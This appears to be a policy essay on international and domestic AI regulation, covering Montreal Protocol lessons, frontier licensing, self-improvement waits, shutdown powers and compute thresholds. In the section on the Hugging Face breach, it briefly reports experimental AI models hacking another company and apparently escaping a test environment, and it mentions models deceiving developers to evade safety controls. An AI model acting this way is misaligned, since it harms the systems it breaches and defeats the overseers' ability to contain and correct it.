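People who want international rules on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as an example. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, draws lessons for AI from it. About two dozen countries signed the protocol in September 1987 and the rest joined over the following two decades, but the episode's introduction describes representatives of all 198 UN member nations coming together in Montreal to sign it.

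Others think the ozone example is misleading. In 2024 Tom Dlal marked the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. A reader replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and easy substitutes, and was therefore a poor guide to climate change or AI. Someone answered that AI was concentrated too, since a handful of companies in a single country had frontier models, and that a government could fairly easily pause most of them for a while, though they did not claim that a pause would be a good idea. The point about a single country was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because Chinese models are only months behind.

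A similar dispute arose in 2023 under Belrose's post, which argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. It was over whether the world had ever given up a powerful technology that was useful and profitable. One commenter said it had, citing CFCs, which were critical to a huge range of products and cheaper than their replacements. He also cited human cloning, which he said the world had banned through a UN declaration, though that 2005 declaration is not binding. He conceded that neither case was exactly what the other person had in mind.

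The CFC phase-out shows that governments can end the use of a profitable product that many people rely on. But CFCs never gave one country power over another. With AI, Belrose argued, each country would expect enormous economic and military gains from refusing to pause. The commenter replied that AI is useful only if it is safe, and that developing it before then is a form of Russian roulette. That reply will persuade only governments that already believe the danger is large.

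The ozone problem also looked harder before 1987 than it does in hindsight. According to Jehn, many economists then believed that countries could not solve a collective problem of this kind, because each would prefer to let the others pay. Several major producers opposed the cuts, and according to Parson, substitutes for CFCs were not ready. Still, the small number of producers was already known in 1987, and it did make an agreement easier.

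The Montreal Protocol was a relatively easy case, but it can still offer lessons on how to design an agreement. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. It proposes splitting the international AI summits into two tracks to separate talks on the safety of advanced AI from wider discussions of its benefits. This is sensible advice for negotiators, but it does not remove governments' reasons for wanting to stay ahead in AI.

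## The middle view: licensing and narrow limits on particular acts

Some people think that a worldwide cap on training goes too far and that better defences alone do too little. They accept that no single rule covers AI risk, since a phishing email and an escaped model have little in common. But a government can use something measurable, such as training compute or spending, to pick out the few developers whose work officials should judge case by case. It can also limit or forbid particular acts. Most countries treat drugs this way, since regulators examine each new medicine before a company may sell it, and selling heroin is a crime.

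The best-known version for AI is the outline Amodei published in November 2026. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits from the technology. He also thinks developers must slow down enough to keep their models safe.

### What a licence would require

Amodei's outline would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and others would not need permission. In June, Anthropic had suggested a way to identify the companies covered. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

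Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed summary of what those companies would have to do:

1. The developer assesses the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and again before its own staff start to use it. It shares sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but need not publish it.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that the government has licensed, test the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They also test how well the company protects the weights from theft.
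3. Evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in large banks.
4. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with each. It can block the training, internal use or release of a model that crosses a threshold without those safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent.

Strictly speaking, this is a power to refuse rather than a licence, since a developer could go ahead if the agency did not object. The difference is fairly small because testing is compulsory.

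Licensing AI models requires more judgment from officials than enforcing a CFC quota did. Under the quota, a government only had to add up weighted tonnes, and honest accountants would reach the same total. An examiner of an AI model has to decide whether a set of tests shows that the safeguards are good enough. Competent examiners could disagree about that, and they have to repeat the assessment for each new model.

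They will also make mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models submitted are dangerous, and compare an ordinary examination with a stricter one:

| Examination | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of dangerous models, wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly blocks 30% of safe ones | 0.5 | 28.5 |

Even in the ordinary examination, about three-quarters of the blocked models are safe. These figures are invented, but any licensing system faces the same choice until its tests improve. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think the tests are too poor for licensing to work at all. They argue, according to Common Dreams, that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

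A company might also game the process. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, supports the rules but expresses doubt that lawmakers can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to fake. The post adds that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was criticising the voluntary evaluators in Amodei's September essay, and the November outline partly answers him by making evaluators compulsory.

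### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is much weaker than his outline:

| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Ground for blocking a model | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Capability above a threshold without matching safeguards |
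| Who can block it | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | A qualified agency, following a set procedure |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states mostly free to go further |

Under the draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who finds such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade the judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

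TechSpot mocks the threshold because $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. Every numerical floor has that problem. The main weakness here is that nobody can estimate how many people a model might kill closely enough to say whether the number is 40 or 60, so the judge would be weighing expert opinions, just as a licensing agency would. The word "imminent" narrows the power further, because a model that could help build a more dangerous successor within a year might pose no imminent risk.

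The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government. A developer with weak evidence of safety would have to wait under a licensing system, but under the draft it may proceed unless the government has strong evidence of danger. The developer holds most of the evidence.

Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which would let the government halt dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports two main complaints, that Anthropic's version makes a model much harder to block and that it lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, since the developer may pay them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive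 before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Bullock liked Amodei's November essay but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted. Amodei has said that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, but Anthropic's support for a particular bill would be better evidence than the essay.

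### Queues and capture

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, opposes any requirement that AI models be approved before release. He calls this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In August remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line for testing, as aircraft and drugs do for years, while China wins. He also predicts regulatory capture, with the largest firms controlling the regulator and using it to keep out competitors.

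The length of the queue can be estimated:

models under review at once = models submitted per year × length of a review in years

If six companies each submitted four models a year and each review took 60 days, about four models would be under review at any time (24 × 60 ÷ 365), which a modest agency could handle. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If all six companies released models at that rate and every version needed its own review, about 40 would be under review at once. The rule would therefore have to define when a new version is different enough to need its own review.

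Sacks's comparison with drugs is somewhat unfair, because companies spend most of those years on their own trials. The American drug regulator aims to finish a standard review in roughly a year. Even that would be far too slow for AI, since Amodei himself puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. The United States could license models and keep that lead only if reviews took weeks, or if export controls delayed China by about as long as the reviews took.

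The worry about capture is also reasonable. If complying cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this argument about evaluators and waiting periods. Anthropic's revenue and spending triggers would exempt most start-ups, but they would not help a challenger that had grown just large enough to compete. Hot Air adds that the outside testers are too close to Anthropic to be independent. It offers little evidence that the company controls them, but few people have the skills to do the testing, and many of them have worked for developers.

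Sacks would rely on developers' own caution and on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union has already chosen stricter liability rules, which start on 9 December. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Liability gives a company a good reason to avoid harms it could afford to pay for. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate millions of victims, and there may be nobody left to sue.

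Another reply is that the United States already has an informal approval system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. It restored access on 1 July. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Sacks defended the administration the next day. Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of action less transparent and less stable than a statute. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, also on thezvi, argues that formal procedures limited to the largest models would be harder to abuse. This is a good argument against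 Sacks's position in practice, but not against someone who also opposes the informal vetoes.

Sacks has since added that officials would use approval to censor models, for instance by demanding changes over "disinformation". Congress could reduce that risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and letting companies appeal. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a right of appeal to the federal courts. Anthropic's narrow draft has an advantage here because a judge could not block a model for its political opinions.

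### A waiting period for self-improvement

The remaining principle in Amodei's outline is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt.

In *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes three stages of recursive self-improvement. First people do research with help from AI, then AI does most of the work under human supervision, and finally AI builds its successor with nobody involved. Parekh puts the industry in the middle stage, and Amodei wants to stop it from reaching the last. He compares waiting to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

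A simplified example shows how it would work. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The table gives the months that have passed when each one is finished:

| Generation | No wait | 3-month wait before each later generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 20.3 |
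| 5 | 11.6 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 26.8 |

The wait keeps generations at least three months apart however fast the AI works, whereas without it any number would fit into the first year. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so it would slow them less than the table suggests.

The wait would have a smaller effect on present research, where people still do much of the work. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that roughly 80% of the increase came from using AI. If these figures are right, removing all AI help would reduce the pace from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, and withholding only the newest model for two or three months would reduce it by less. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted most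 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him, since a three-month minimum still allows up to four generations a year. An agency would have to lengthen the wait as models improved, so it would have to make the same difficult judgements as a licensing agency.

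A time limit is easy to measure, but the act it restricts is harder to define. Someone has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone, much as chemical firms moved to gases that were not yet on the ozone treaty's list. Officials also have to separate capability research from safety research, but some work is both, such as when an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in software that both teams use.

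Anthropic's own 14-day trial shows how hard compliance is to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company sees when the period begins, and that the company decides which work counts as safety. Its essay mentions no published log. A law could require one, since a company's computers can record every request to a model. Evaluators inside the company could then inspect a sample, but they would still depend on the company to show them all of its systems.

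### California's cap and shutdown power

In November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, published recommendations that go further. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems, and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Developers would have to build off switches that their AI systems cannot disable, and independent evaluators would monitor them continuously.

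None of this was law when the legislature prepared to return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin, who supports the plan, argues that California can act faster than Congress, whose legislation the president would probably veto. He also argues that companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. The rules would not reach developers with no business in California, and companies might challenge them in court.

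The cap on research is closer to a CFC quota than anything in Amodei's outline is, because it limits a quantity. A company running AI researchers on 5,000 chips around the clock would use 5,000 × 24 × 30, or 3.6 million, chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its billing records would show the total.

Legislators would have to choose what to include in that number. The AI researchers might launch experiments that use 30 million chip-hours on other machines. If the cap covered only the chips running the AI researchers, the company could stay within it while the AI researchers directed nearly all of its research. If the cap covered the experiments as well, it would also restrict work in which people made most of the decisions. Members of the ozone treaty faced a similar choice over feedstocks.

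The power to order a shutdown is easier to define, but it works only while the developer holds the weights. The events of June suggest that a company can cut off a model within hours. Wiblin's account does not settle what counts as an emergency, and an official would probably have to decide before the facts were clear. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the homeland security secretary a similar power.

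### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years. Sanders argues that slowing AI development is not enough, comparing it to easing off the accelerator instead of braking when racing towards a cliff.

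One advantage of a ban over a licence is that no examiner would have to decide whether a superintelligence was safe enough. But someone would still have to decide whether a system was a superintelligence. AI models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so the answer would depend on which tasks count. Testing could settle the question only after training, when the banned system would already exist.

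The Montreal Protocol avoided this difficulty by restricting named chemicals. If it had banned "damage to the ozone layer" instead, each producer could have argued that its own gas did no measurable harm. A ban on superintelligence also needs something measurable to restrict, such as training compute, which MIRI's draft treaty limits. The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill might work this way if Congress defined "advanced" in measurable terms. OpenAI's leaders said on 30 November that they also wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, but they gave no numerical threshold either.

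### Two narrow rules for particular dangers

Some dangers that AI might worsen have a narrow point of control outside the AI industry, such as the companies that make DNA to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. This would stop some people from turning an AI model's instructions into a weapon, whichever model they had used.

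Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. At the end of 2025 no American law required every supplier to screen, and Britain had only voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

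Buyers can evade screening by splitting a sequence between several suppliers or by using a benchtop machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. AI can also help disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software makers updated their programs, about 3% of the most worrying designs still got through. The researchers tested this on computers and did not make the toxins.

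The other rule is that a human must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control in 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle, and that December Congress made it American policy that a launch should require deliberate human action. These are statements of policy, and by the end of 2025 no treaty bound the nine nuclear-armed states to the rule.

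A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch would be easier to accept than most, since no leader wants to give up that decision. Verifying compliance would be much harder, because no government will let a rival inspect its launch systems. Under the rule, a person who relies on a faulty AI warning could still make the wrong decision.

### Scores on the five tests

The scores below are rough ratings of each rule against the danger it is meant to reduce. They apply only if a law requires the rule and penalizes violations.

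| Rule | Act can be named | Few actors | Outsiders can check | Removes most of the harm | People can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for frontier models | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cap on compute for AI research by AI | Partly | Yes | Partly | Depends on the level | Mostly |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | For a short time |
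| Ban on superintelligence | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it holds | Disputed |
| DNA screening | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

The AI rules all score well on the number of actors because only a few companies work at the frontier, but that advantage disappears once somebody publishes a capable model's weights. The ban scores well on the fourth test only because its wording covers everything its supporters fear, and that breadth makes it impossible to apply as written. The wait scores badly on that test because it only delays dangerous models, although the extra months could be valuable if researchers used them to find faults.

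DNA screening comes closest to the CFC controls. Inspectors could place test orders for dangerous sequences and see which suppliers filled them, without evaluating any AI model. The main obstacles are suppliers that don't screen and benchtop DNA synthesizers, and a law could cover both. Such a law would not address cyberattacks or loss of control, so other rules would be needed too.

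## Does training compute track dangerous capability?

A compute cap and many licensing proposals use the size of a training run to identify models of concern. The three views of AI first disagree about whether this works. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect harm to arise when models are used, doubt that anything about a training run reveals much about how dangerous a model is.

Training compute behaves somewhat like a gas that becomes more destructive every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each FLOP. A kilogram of CFC-12 destroys about as much ozone today as it did in 1987, so the ozone negotiators could give the gas a fixed damage rating per kilogram and cut the tonnage. If each kilogram had instead become three times as destructive every year, a country allowed 9,000 tonnes would have had to cut to 3,000 tonnes after one year and 1,000 after two just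 to keep the damage constant.

### The thresholds in law

The EU and three American states have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with a framework that Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as inspired by California's.

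| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53, large developers | As above, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
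| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers, under a framework similar to California's | Yearly independent audits, besides disclosure | Audits from 2028 |

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains which Californian duties apply to everyone above the compute threshold and which apply only to large companies. The 72-hour deadline comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the New York and Illinois dates come from Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

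These thresholds don't forbid any training runs, whereas the treaty caps would. A developer that crosses a threshold must publish documents and report accidents. In California, a large developer that fails to do this risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That penalty is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the law works mostly by making information public.

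California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and modification as well as in the original training run (La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The EU also counts further training. Both laws are therefore harder to evade than a rule that counts only pre-training compute.

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds when the EU and American figures were new. They argued that developers can estimate compute in advance, that outsiders can check it, and that a high threshold exempts small companies and universities because large runs are expensive. They accepted that compute is a crude guide to risk, and wanted officials to use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what their developers have to do.

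Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast to support a fixed number. One of her examples was that Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger one from the year before. A common rule of thumb shows how much less compute the smaller model took:

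training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. For the two models:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the compute. Any line drawn between the two would have caught the wrong one.

Hooker also pointed out that governments had set their compute thresholds at or above the level used to train the largest models of the day, so nobody had evidence that models became dangerous at that level. She recommended thresholds that change as the field develops, and a risk index that combines compute with other measurements.

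Heim and Koessler also expected the thresholds to need revision, but the two positions differ on whether a threshold that sometimes flags the wrong model is still worth having. California's expert panel accepted compute as a starting point in June 2025 but wanted thresholds that also consider test results, number of commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The legislature adopted thresholds based on compute and revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned within weeks of the signing that better methods might allow risky models to be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that the law did not cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

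### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so for a year outsiders could only guess whether that warning had come true. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. He concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people assume, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

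If he is right, California's compute threshold already misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 as long as it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to frontier models, and a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not one, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, though another company in the same position could lawfully release such a model without one.

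The claim has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic reported it about itself, gave no total for any particular model, and did not name the exceptions to "most", which could be its strongest models. It may also matter whether Anthropic counted further training the way SB 53 does. The company also has an interest in looking efficient because it has filed to go public (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

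McCandlish used the figures to argue for a lower threshold, which he said would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors'. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason to keep quiet. The claim is plausible, but nobody has published the audit of Anthropic's computing records that could settle it.

#### The Hugging Face breach

McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the July breach of Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI models outside the law.

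Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the law did not cover the breach and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considered this a mistake. It is much less clear that the compute threshold was the reason. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute those models took, and SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The breach met neither condition. The nearest fit is a clause about a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, and lawyers could argue about whether escaping a test environment qualifies.

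The proposals to repair the law mostly address that definition. In September Governor Newsom asked his advisers whether to widen it to more kinds of loss of control, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November his panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline in place of the 15-day one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists no new compute threshold among the recommendations. OpenAI asked the state to require that models still in training or testing be monitored for conduct such as breaking through another company's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

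McCandlish may therefore have identified one of two reasons. A threshold of 10²⁵ might have brought OpenAI's models under the law, but OpenAI could still have said it had no critical incident to report.

### How fast a fixed line erodes

A short formula shows what better methods do to a threshold. Let *C* be the compute that a given level of ability takes today, and *r* the factor by which improved methods cut that amount each year. After *t* years:

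compute needed = C ÷ rᵗ

The amount falls tenfold after 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years. The answer depends heavily on *r*, and researchers disagree about it.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or roughly 3. Their range of five to fourteen months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts scores from many tests on a single scale. They found a faster rate that was still broadly consistent with earlier work, so a factor of 6 a year is a reasonable round number for the higher case.

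Aaron Scher of MIRI, who helped draft its treaty, went much further that month. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he compared models that first reached a given score with later models that matched it using less compute.

| Rate (r) | Time for a need of 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ | Need after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
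| 60 times a year | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Scher's figure is higher partly because he measures how fast developers catch up with existing models. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, while a developer at the frontier has to invent its methods. Companies also tune small models to do well on popular tests, which would make catching up look faster than it is. Still, the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a law meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, even if Scher's figure of 60 turns out to be several times too high.

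Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, about 1.2 years before McCandlish's statement. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the signing would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of the statement at the lower rate of improvement, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 6 times a year. McCandlish's disclosure roughly matches these estimates.

The estimates come from general tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, so the compute needed to find software vulnerabilities or help with a biological weapon may fall at a different rate. The decline might also speed up. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

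### What a count of initial training misses

Better pre-training methods weaken the link between training compute and capability. Developers can also add capability at other stages, which a count of initial training compute would miss.

#### Further training

Reinforcement learning is the stage after pre-training in which developers reward good answers. Recent evidence on its effect comes from a disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

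In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a pre-trained model predicts text (OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

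Lower scores are better. GPT‑3.5 scored 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token. GPT‑4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, which corresponds to a probability above about 45%.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by comparing such scores with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

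| Model | Log-perplexity after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet they are 22 points apart on the index. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than o3 but a weaker model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal pre-training scores but rose from 130 to 133 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, which shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together although they are almost three years apart.

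These figures weaken the case for any rule that counts only pre-training compute. They are less of a problem for SB 53, which also counts compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is just over California's threshold, though pre-training alone falls well below it. Counting cumulative compute doesn't help when a small amount of further training produces a large gain in capability, as may have happened with the early reasoning models.

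#### Compute at the time of use

A finished model can also do better if its user spends more on inference. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10% of attempts, and the attacker can tell at once whether an attack works. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so the true figure would be lower. The extra nineteen attempts don't add to the model's training compute, so neither the EU's nor California's threshold counts them.

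A law could hardly count the compute that customers will use to run a model, because the developer does not know in advance how much they will spend. Evaluators could still test the model with a generous budget to see what a well-funded attacker might achieve.

#### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The student learns from worked answers the teacher has already found, so it needs much less compute than the teacher did.

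In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a trillion tokens of output would capture most of what a frontier model can do, though he admitted he had no idea whether this was right. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25 million. If the teacher used 10¹² FLOP to produce each token, an illustrative figure for a large model, the total would be 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Even if a law counted that compute toward the student's total, the student would usually remain below the threshold.

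American officials have accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of training on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from this and how much from the company's own engineers. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. But officials can enforce such a rule only if they know that distillation took place, and a developer that distilled a model in violation of its terms of service will not tell them.

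### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic had wanted a lower compute threshold for some time. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked the state to later widen the range of compute it regulated (La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*). McCandlish says the company saw 10²⁶ operations as a starting point and has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026.

On 17 October, while Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress, David Sacks asked on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was "still the frontier" and wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated his criticism on 30 November, after Amodei's essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his complaint about the burden on small firms and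 puts frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's statement came four days later. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, their compute was less than ten times the proposed line. Both figures could be right, since other developers may use far more compute than Anthropic. But then 10²⁷ is a poor description of the frontier, because some frontier models need much less.

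Sacks is on firmer ground about cost. A chip rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and in use 40% of the time would need about 7 million hours for 10²⁵ FLOP. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Size of run | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $140 million |
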